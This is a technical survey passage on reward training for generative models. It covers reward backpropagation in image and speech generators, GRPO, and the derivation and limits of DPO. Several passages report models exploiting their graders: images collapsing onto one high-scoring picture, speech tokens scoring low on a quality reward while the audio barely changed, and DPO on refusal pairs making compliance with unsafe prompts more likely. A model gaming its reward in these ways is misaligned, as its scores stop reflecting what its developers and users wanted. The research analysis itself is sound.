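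The score-function estimator avoids this problem because it never multiplies derivatives along the chain. Suh and colleagues proved an upper bound on its variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't depend on how large the simulator's derivatives are. Doubling the length of an answer may double the variance of REINFORCE, but it can square the factor by which a pathwise gradient magnifies small changes. In their experiments, pathwise gradients worked better than score-function gradients when one object pushed another through a soft spring, and worse when the spring was stiff.

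They proposed a weighted mixture of the two estimators that shifts towards the score function where it detects a jump. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed that the failures are real, but found that the mixture needed a setting tuned separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million.

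On three standard control tasks, bias mattered less than variance, even after the researchers made the contacts in two of them 10 and 50 times as stiff. A simple mixture that weights each estimator by the inverse of its variance, separately at every time step, worked at least as well as methods designed to detect jumps. For example, if the pathwise gradient has a variance of 1 at some step and the score-function gradient has a variance of 9, the pathwise gradient gets 90% of the weight. Pure score-function training did worst on the cart-and-pole task but beat pure pathwise training on the hopping robot.

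These results show that differentiability can help in long, partly discontinuous tasks if the algorithm can also use the score function. They apply only partly to text. A robot's motion is smooth between contacts, so its pathwise gradient is accurate most of the time. Text has a jump at every token, and its exact pathwise gradient is zero throughout. Any method that combined the two gradient estimators would have to use a relaxed version of the pathwise gradient, such as Gumbel-softmax, whose bias does not disappear between jumps.

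The relaxation suits diffusion language models better, which begin with masked positions and fill them in over several passes. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradient to adjust the logits at the masked positions during generation. The reward model receives a mixture of blended and real tokens, in proportions set by the diffusion model's uncertainty at each position. The gradient reaches the logits directly, without passing back through a long chain of earlier words, but the reward model must still score input that contains blended tokens.

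Continuous approximations are still used in part elsewhere. Some speech systems train through Gumbel-softmax, and some text methods use the reward model's gradients only to decide how much to weight each token. Even *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which lets a model reason in blends of token embeddings made with Gumbel noise, updates the model with a policy-gradient loss.

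## Images and speech, where the reward's gradient can reach the model

Work on images and speech suggests that discreteness is not the main reason alignment training relies on scores alone. Images consist of continuous numbers, and researchers began differentiating the reward in 2023, yet many went back to policy gradients two years later. Some speech generators emit discrete tokens, as text models do, but researchers got Gumbel-softmax to work on them, so the reward's gradient could reach the model.

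### Backpropagating a reward into an image generator

A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers and turns it into a picture over dozens of steps, each of which removes some noise. In flow matching, a closely related method, a network $v_\theta$ predicts the direction in which the picture should change, and each step moves a distance $h_i$ that way:

$$x_{i-1} = x_i - h_i\, v_\theta(x_i)$$

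All the randomness lies in the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the image model's weights, so the finished picture $x_0$ is a smooth function of those weights. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this the essential difference from language models in *LeapAlign*. If the reward model is a neural network that takes pictures as input, the chain rule can be used to calculate the gradient of its score with respect to the image model's weights. The reward model also receives an ordinary picture, which avoids the problem of scoring blended tokens.

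Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, calling their method DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 50 steps, scored them, and backpropagated the score through all 50 steps. Their first reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates pictures from 1 to 10, and their 45 prompts were names of common animals. They compared DRaFT with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a policy-gradient method from the same year, which reached a rating of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures. The most efficient form of DRaFT maximized the rating more than 200 times faster, though the conditions were favourable, with a single differentiable reward and very simple prompts.

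DRaFT worked better when it used less of the gradient. In the truncated version, DRaFT-K, backpropagation covers only the last $K$ steps and treats the picture before them as fixed. $K = 1$ gave the best reward for the computation spent, and the aesthetic results got worse as $K$ rose above 10. The gradients also grew with $K$, because the chain rule multiplies in another factor for every step:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_i} = \prod_{m=1}^{i}\left(I - h_m \frac{\partial v_\theta(x_m)}{\partial x_m}\right)$$

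This is the long-chain problem that Suh and colleagues found in robot simulators. Clipping large gradients closed only part of the gap.

Training on the last step is enough, even though the early steps settle the layout of a picture. The network uses the same weights at every step, so an update computed at the last one also affects the earlier ones. When Clark and colleagues switched the new weights on for only part of the process, they found that the early steps contributed to the improvement as well.

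Two methods related to DRaFT-1 appear in later comparisons. DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished picture, repeats the last step and sums the gradients, which made it about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more computation. ReFL, a slightly earlier method, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture directly from there, and differentiates only that prediction.

### Memory and overfitting

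Clark and colleagues kept backpropagation's memory use manageable by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest, and by training a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) instead of the whole network. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) write in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* that storing the activations of a full run is infeasible for models of today's size.

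LeapAlign is one attempt to train the early steps anyway. It generates a picture normally, picks two earlier points in the process at random, and connects them to the finished picture by two large leaps. Backpropagation goes through only the leaps, so memory use stays constant. A leap doesn't land exactly where the real process went, so the method uses the straight-through device, replacing the real process with the leap in the backward calculation. The resulting gradient is biased, but the exact gradient, though available, takes too much memory and is unstable.

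The bias has familiar consequences. Wang and colleagues observed that the reward could collapse when the gap between the leap's endpoint and the real picture became very large. Their own methods, called FlowBP, shrink the gap with more accurate leaps or remove it by replaying the recorded steps. They trained several image models on HPSv2.1, a network that predicts human preferences, and also measured GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. These are the results for FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model:

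| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 68.3 |
| DRTune | 0.392 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP, more accurate leaps | 0.413 | 69.9 |

DRTune trains several steps but stops the gradient from flowing between them. Among the four older methods, DRaFT-LV raised the training reward least but the GenEval score most, so a method that optimizes the reward better doesn't necessarily produce images closer to what the user asked for.

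Training on the reward's gradient can quickly exploit a grader's weaknesses as well as improve the images, and overfitting to the reward appeared in the first experiments. Clark and colleagues saw the pictures improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one high-scoring image. A model trained on an earlier version of the preference score made its pictures more colourful but less photorealistic, and a model trained on several rewards sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style. Scaling down the added weights after training worked better against overfitting than a KL penalty or early stopping. In another experiment, they deliberately trained the generator to fool an image classifier, which then labelled pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats, although the animals had kept their shapes and only acquired cat-like textures.

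Liang and colleagues guard against overfitting with a loss of $\max(0, \lambda - r)$, whose gradient is zero once the reward $r$ passes a threshold $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues adopted the same loss with a threshold of 0.55, but the best average reward in their tests was 0.44, so rewards can rarely have reached the threshold.

### Why policy gradients came back

DDPO treats every denoising step as a decision. The network computes a mean $m_\theta(x)$ for the next picture, and the sampler adds random noise of size $s$:

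$$x_{\text{next}} = m_\theta(x) + s\,\varepsilon, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{\text{next}} \mid x) = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{\partial m_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \varepsilon$$

The second formula is the score function, which REINFORCE multiplies by the advantage. It resembles the formula for evolution strategies, except that the noise is in the picture instead of the weights. Each step treats the pictures before and after it as fixed data, so a program can backpropagate through any one step at a time instead of through a long chain of them.

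The usual sampler for flow-matching models adds no noise after the start, which was an obstacle to using GRPO. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning needs randomness to explore. In 2025, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought GRPO to these models by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every stage. So researchers made a differentiable sampler random in order to use an algorithm from language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes explosive growth in such work since mid-2025, in video, speech and 3D generation as well as still images.

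The strongest reason for the change is the choice of rewards. A program can count the objects in a picture or check the spelling on a sign, but its output has no useful derivative. Liang and colleagues leave such rewards to future work. Convenience probably mattered too, since GRPO was already popular for language models. If so, the discreteness of text influenced image training indirectly, by determining which algorithm was available to adopt.

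Policy-gradient methods have also become much faster. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide them into two families in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. The first, which includes DDPO and Flow-GRPO, uses the probability of every step. The second treats the finished picture as a single decision, which requires the probability of the whole picture. That probability is intractable for a flow model, so these methods use the ordinary training loss in its place. They generate a group of pictures, score them, add noise to each one, and train the network to undo the noise, weighting each picture by its advantage. They reportedly train up to about 50 times as fast as the step-by-step family.

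A language model can compute the exact probability of any answer, an advantage that discussions of text's non-differentiability tend to leave out. REINFORCE can therefore use that probability directly instead of an approximation. For image models, the pathwise gradient is easy to define and the score function is awkward to compute, while the reverse is true for language models.

As of 2026, whether backpropagating the reward or using a policy gradient works better depends on the reward. Liang and colleagues report that LeapAlign, trained with differentiable rewards, improved a FLUX model more than GRPO-based methods did on several measures of preference and quality. When only a program can compute the reward, the evidence favors policy gradients. Passaro and colleagues used one to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on GenEval and reached 0.95, or 95 on the scale of the table above.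 The best method that backpropagated a preference score got 69.9. The base models and training prompts differ, so the size of the gap means little, but being able to train directly on GenEval is an obvious advantage when GenEval is also the test.

Both approaches have led to overfitting. The survey describes visual reward models as especially easy to exploit, and strong policy-gradient training makes pictures too alike. To counter this, Passaro and colleagues add a term to each picture's reward that favours variety or closeness to the original model's output. At matched reward, this raised diversity by up to 29% over training with only a KL penalty, and their method still trained 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO. One version measures variety with a neural network but uses the network's output as a plain number, so no gradient passes through it.

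### DiffRO

Speech is the reverse case. In CosyVoice, a family of text-to-speech systems from Alibaba, a language model converts text into a sequence of speech tokens, 25 per second of audio in the versions discussed here. A flow-matching model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, and a vocoder network turns the spectrogram into sound. The language model samples each token from a fixed vocabulary, as a text generator does.

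Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, nevertheless trained it with the reward's gradient. Their method, DiffRO, works as follows:

1. The developers train a speech recognizer that reads speech tokens instead of sound. They took an existing recognizer, replaced its audio input with a table of token embeddings, and trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech.
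2. The language model receives a text $Y$ and predicts a distribution over speech tokens at each position. Gumbel-softmax turns the distributions into a differentiable sequence $\tilde U$.
3. The recognizer reads $\tilde U$ and computes the probability of the text that the system was supposed to speak. The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

$$R(Y) = \sum_n \log P_{\text{ASR}}(Y_n \mid Y_{<n}, \tilde U)$$

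4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of $R$ through the recognizer and the relaxed tokens into the language model's weights. The loss also includes a KL penalty.

The flow-matching model and the vocoder take no part in training. Gao and colleagues used 10,000 texts and then tested the finished audio with other speech recognizers. The table gives word error rates in percent, where lower is better. Extra training on recordings of five Mandarin speakers had made the fine-tuned version worse in its other languages.

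| Model | Chinese | English | Difficult Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| With DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| Fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| With DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| With DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

DiffRO halved the Chinese error rate and beat DPO in every column of the table. The comparison somewhat favours DiffRO because it optimized only for accurate transcription, which is what the table reports. For DPO, the team generated five recordings of each text and chose the better and worse ones by speaker similarity as well as transcription errors. But the test recognizers transcribed real audio and differed from the one used in training, so the speech did become more intelligible.

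DiffRO also lowered error rates in a stronger system. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut the half-billion-parameter model's Chinese error rate from 1.16% to 0.75%. On a harder multilingual test, the model's Korean error rate fell from 12.8% to 4.02%. The voices became slightly less similar to the speakers they were meant to copy.

### What made the tokens easier to differentiate through

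The reward model and the policy share a vocabulary, which Nel's GRADE also required for text. This is easy to arrange in speech because the same laboratory builds the tokenizer, the generator and the recognizer. The tokens also keep most of the information used for recognition. On a standard Chinese test, the recognizer had an error rate of 7.70% when working from tokens, compared with 7.59% for the original recognizer working from sound, although accuracy fell more in English.

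The transcription target also helps. Unlike a request for helpful advice, a text-to-speech task specifies in advance which words the output must contain, so the reward is the likelihood of a known sequence, with a separate term for each unit of text. If the model mispronounces the fourth word, the gradient can single out the tokens around it.

In Du and colleagues' formula, each relaxed token depends on the earlier tokens of an existing recording, not on the relaxed tokens before it. The gradient therefore passes through only the recognizer and one prediction per position, whereas GRADE's gradient had to run back through the whole generation process.

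Speech tokens may be easier to interpolate between than text tokens. CosyVoice's tokenizer makes them by rounding continuous measurements to a grid, so a point between two neighbouring tokens could correspond to an intermediate sound. This is only a plausible explanation, since the recognizer learns its own embedding for each token, and those embeddings may not preserve the grid's arrangement.

### A score that moved without the sound

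Gao and colleagues also trained reward models for emotion and sound quality. With the emotion reward, the share of angry Chinese sentences that a classifier recognized as angry rose from 76% to 84%, and the system learned to laugh and sob without any recordings labelled for emotion. The same classifier had supplied the labels for training the reward model, so this test is less independent than the one for transcription.

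The quality reward failed. The researchers asked for speech with a quality score of 2, and compared the reward model's estimate from the tokens with a separate estimate from the finished audio:

| Target | Estimate from tokens | Estimate from audio | Estimate from re-encoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

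With a target of 2, the reward model's estimate fell by 1.62 points, while the audio quality fell by only 0.07. For the last column, the team converted the finished audio back into tokens and scored those with the same reward model, which gave 3.47. The sound itself had therefore changed little, and most of the discrepancy did not come from differences in how the two measures score audio.

Gao and colleagues explain that the language model had learned to produce noisy tokens, but the flow-matching model and the vocoder, both trained on clean audio, removed the noise. DiffRO had optimized the tokens, and their score no longer matched the final audio. The mismatch didn't hurt the word error rate because the tokens largely determine the words, while the later networks determine much of the sound. A reward applied at an intermediate stage, where the gradient can reach it, is useful only for properties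 already determined at that stage.

### Both kinds of gradient in one system

Some properties of speech are easier to state as rules than to learn as a network. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, give the example of duration: during training, systems tend to slow down because slow speech is easier to transcribe. A rule can compare a recording's length with the median of its group, which suits GRPO. They therefore tried the two methods separately and together on CosyVoice 2, with a harder test set than before:

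| Training | Chinese errors | English errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 6.07% |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 5.97% |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 5.69% |
| Both | 3.78% | 6.24% |
| Both, filtered | 3.38% | 5.40% |
| Both, filtered, with duration rule | 3.33% | 5.28% |

Adding the GRPO and DiffRO losses together worked worse than DiffRO alone, and in English it was worse than no training. GRPO needs varied samples, but at the temperature that produced them, some sequences kept repeating a token or never stopped. Differentiating the reward on those sequences did harm. The filter applies DiffRO only to samples with a positive advantage, so GRPO discourages the bad sequences while DiffRO refines the good ones. DiffRO alone was also more stable than GRPO alone or the unfiltered mixture, both of which deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps.

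Alibaba carried this design into a commercial system, which Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*. GRPO trains the language model on a weighted sum of four rewards, for content, duration, diversity and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). A filtered DiffRO term joins it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}^{+}_{\text{DiffRO}}$$

The plus sign means that DiffRO uses only samples that did at least as well as their group's average. The team also drops extreme failures from the GRPO updates. The team says it uses both methods because GRPO compares whole sequences, while DiffRO supplies corrections for individual tokens. All of these rewards are computed from the tokens, before any audio is generated. In *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation*, a retrospective on the CosyVoice line, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) defend this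 choice on the grounds that rendering audio for every sample takes a lot of computation.

In an earlier stage of training, the flow-matching model takes the language model's hidden states as input instead of the chosen tokens. These hidden states are the continuous vectors from which the language model predicts the tokens. Because this connection is differentiable, the error in the reconstructed sound can be backpropagated into the language model. The discrete tokens are still used as a prediction target and for planning what to say.

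In the final stage, Xiang and colleagues train the flow-matching model for speaker similarity, intelligibility and sound quality. The model is continuous from end to end and the scores come from neural networks, yet the team makes the sampler random and uses GRPO. The discrete half of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS therefore receives both a reward gradient and a policy gradient, while the continuous half receives only a policy gradient, which is the opposite of what differentiability alone would suggest.

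The team settled for an error rate of 0.84% on the Chinese test, where CosyVoice 3 had reached 0.71%, because more aggressive optimization consistently made speech less natural and expressive. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes the same problem in a system trained by GRPO alone, so the reward's gradient is not the cause. Rewards based on transcription flattened the pitch and phrasing of the speech. Repeated rounds of DPO, each with about 200 pairs of recordings that people had compared, restored a conversational tone and kept the error rate competitive.

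## Direct preference optimization: training on stored pairs of answers

The speech team that used DPO to restore a conversational tone trained on recordings that people had already compared, so each round needed no reward model and no fresh samples. Text developers adopted DPO for the same convenience. DPO turns an exact formula for the best policy into a loss on stored text, where ordinary backpropagation works, so it doesn't need to pass a gradient through a sampled token or estimate one from scores.

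### A formula for the best policy

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$ it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

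$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and putting this expression into the objective simplifies it to

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

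The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 and answer B 0.40, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.80 with $\beta = 1$, 0.92 with $\beta = 0.5$, and above 0.9999 with $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further towards the answer with the higher reward.

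Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work, and it already appears in the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, who used it only as a benchmark. The reward in their sentiment experiment was known, so they could estimate how well the best policy would do by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. PPO fell well short of this optimum after the usual 2 million rollouts, although longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was impractical for policies far from the original model because the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 22,000 per prompt at a divergence of 10.

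For the same reason, developers cannot use $\pi^*$ directly as their model. Generating from it token by token would require sums like $Z(x)$, which run over every possible answer.

### The constant that cancels

Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train towards $\pi^*$ without computing $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. This leaves only the probabilities of the two answers under the best policy and the reference model.

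The last step replaces the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its weights until it predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

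This is the loss for training a reward model, except that $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can take this form after adding a suitable constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy has made the first answer about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the second about a twentieth as likely. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which gives a margin of 0.5, a predicted preference probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The gradient is

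$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin. The update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with a weight of $0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.038$. The weight is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly:

| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Weight |
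|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.062 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.038 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate if the loss raised one answer's probability and lowered the other's without the weighting.

The bracketed term in the DPO gradient contains the same score functions that REINFORCE uses. But REINFORCE has to sample its answers from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a stored dataset.

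### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO generates no text during training and keeps no reward model or value network in memory. It also removes the variance that comes from sampling answers, so the only remaining noise comes from the choice of pairs in each batch. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta \log Z(x)$ would be a useful baseline in a policy-gradient method, since it is constant for each prompt. PPO has to learn a value network to approximate a similar baseline, but in DPO the constant cancels.

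DPO's derivation works for both discrete and continuous answers. It requires a KL penalty, because with $\beta = 0$ the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers and there is no log-ratio to solve for. It also requires the exact probability of each answer, which language models can compute easily and image generators can't. DPO therefore suits text because these probabilities are available, which has little to do with sampling blocking gradients.

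The drawback is that the policy gets no feedback on what it currently writes. Each pair contains two answers written by another model or by an earlier version of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues advise using pairs from the reference model itself. If no such pairs exist, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

The DPO paper's own tests favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written references about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. In a sentiment task with a known reward function, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on that function. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines varied in quality. For dialogue, the team couldn't get a PPO model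 trained by someone else to beat the base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

### How both answers can become less likely

The second and fourth rows of the table have the same loss. In the fourth, training has reduced the preferred answer to about 37% of its former probability, but it has reduced the rejected answer's probability further. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it does not penalize this drop. Since probabilities sum to 1, the probability that both answers lose must go to answers outside the pair.

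This couldn't happen if every answer had its own separate logit, because the update would raise one logit, lower another and leave the rest alone. A real network shares its weights among all answers. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and the model has three possible replies. A polite refusal has a probability of 0.40, a curt refusal 0.10 and compliance 0.50. The data prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. Suppose also that one weight governs refusing in general, and that increasing it by 1 adds 1 to the logit of the polite refusal and 2 to that of the curt one. DPO can widen the gap by lowering this weight:

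| Reply | Before | After lowering the weight by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Compliance (not in the data) | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The polite refusal was 4 times as likely as the curt one and is now 11 times as likely, so the loss has fallen, but the model is also much more likely to comply. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and reports that using such pairs to train models to refuse unsafe prompts could shift probability to answers with the opposite meaning. This happened when the preferred and rejected answers had similar internal representations, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented it.

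*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The reference model produces two answers with probability 0.5 each and never produces a third. The training data contain a single comparison, between the first two answers. A policy that gives the preferred answer probability 0.1, the rejected answer 0 and the unseen third answer 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. PPO could never converge to this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer with zero reference probability. The example doesn't show that DPO training would usually find such a policy, and a softmax never gives exactly zero probability. But it does show a weakness of DPO, which compares the policy with the reference model only on the stored answers, whereas PPO measures the KL divergence on the policy's own answers.

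A falling probability isn't always harmful, because if the stored answers are mediocre, a better policy should generate them less often. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the preferred answers became less likely in all their training runs, including those that produced the best policies, though the decline was clearest in the offline runs.

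### Variants

Several later losses change one part of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if the data contain one clear label for each pair, the policy can keep widening the margin indefinitely. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists others. ORPO drops the reference model and adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers, KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each individual answer, and two listwise methods learn from rankings of several answers. Lambert warns that losses without a reference model are more sensitive to the learning rate, and suggests changing the data before changing the loss, since the data usually matter more.

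### Evidence that fresh answers help

Xu and colleagues were among the first to challenge DPO's early results. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on a public set of comparisons about helpful and harmless dialogue, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. A second dataset had separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and evaluation models that took no part in training scored the results:

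| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own answers instead of the dataset's pairs, after the same fine-tuning | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO did badly at first because the model was first trained on one dataset and the pairs of answers came from another. When the team had the model generate new answers in each round of training and used a reward model to label them, DPO became as safe as PPO but remained much less helpful.

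PPO did far better than DPO in competitive programming. On the CodeContests benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. A score of zero suggests that the training run collapsed, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO could have done. PPO also needed careful setup. On introductory problems from another coding benchmark, a basic version with small batches cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%.

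PPO and DPO differ in their loss, their use of a reward model and the source of their answers, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of the source of answers by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to relabel four public datasets. They trained the offline policies directly on these labelled pairs. They trained the online policies on the policies' own new answers, compared by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same labelled pairs. Online training gave better policies at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, although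 they did not equalize computation.

They then tested possible explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. The policy had the same data as the online one but did little better than before, except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Light shuffling did no harm.
- **Better answers.** Pairs written by the final online policy, which was much stronger, barely improved on the supervised starting point. Pairs written by a model close to the starting policy helped more.
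- **Better judgment.** As classifiers of stored pairs, offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time, and online policies less than half the time. Yet the online policies wrote better answers.
- **Larger models.** The gap persisted as the policies grew.

The first two results suggest that comparisons are most useful when they are between answers the policy is currently likely to give. The third shows a weakness in DPO's premise that a policy trained to rank answers will also write good ones.

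### Why two equivalent methods differ

In theory, there should be no gap between DPO and two-stage RLHF. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and both are optimized perfectly. Two-stage RLHF's online training also adds no human information, because the reward model learned from the same pairs and its labels on new answers are not new human judgments.

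They still found a gap after controlling for more than earlier studies had. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss with identical settings in the online and offline conditions. In the online condition, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points over a wide range of dataset sizes. A round of online training even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO on the same human data.

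Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that recognizing a good summary is often easier than writing one, so a network can learn a good reward model from fewer examples than a good policy. RLHF learns the reward model first, then searches only for policies that score well under it. DPO learns the policy directly from the pairs, which is harder, even though a formula converts one into the other. As evidence, they found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than reward models built from token probabilities, as DPO's are. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good as a larger one at picking the best of several summaries.

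If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this twice. With summaries of only two words, online training gained about 1 point. When the reward was overlap with a hidden reference summary, so that a good judge would need to know the reference text, it gained nothing. The two-word result could also be explained by coverage, since stored pairs cover a much larger share of such short answers. Coverage doesn't explain the overlap result as easily, but a reward model that can't see the reference summary may be too poor a judge to help. Swamy and colleagues present their account as the one they found the least evidence against, and it remains the best available.

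### Fresh answers without PPO

These experiments also show that developers can replace DPO's fixed dataset while keeping its loss. In one early version, described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two answers to each prompt, another language model picks the better one, and training applies the DPO loss to the pair.

Online DPO is closer to REINFORCE than its derivation suggests. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. The update is then exactly $\beta$ times the REINFORCE update with two answers per prompt, a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and the leave-one-out baseline. The two methods diverge later, as the margins grow. Because online DPO samples answers during training, it also brings back the variance from sampling.

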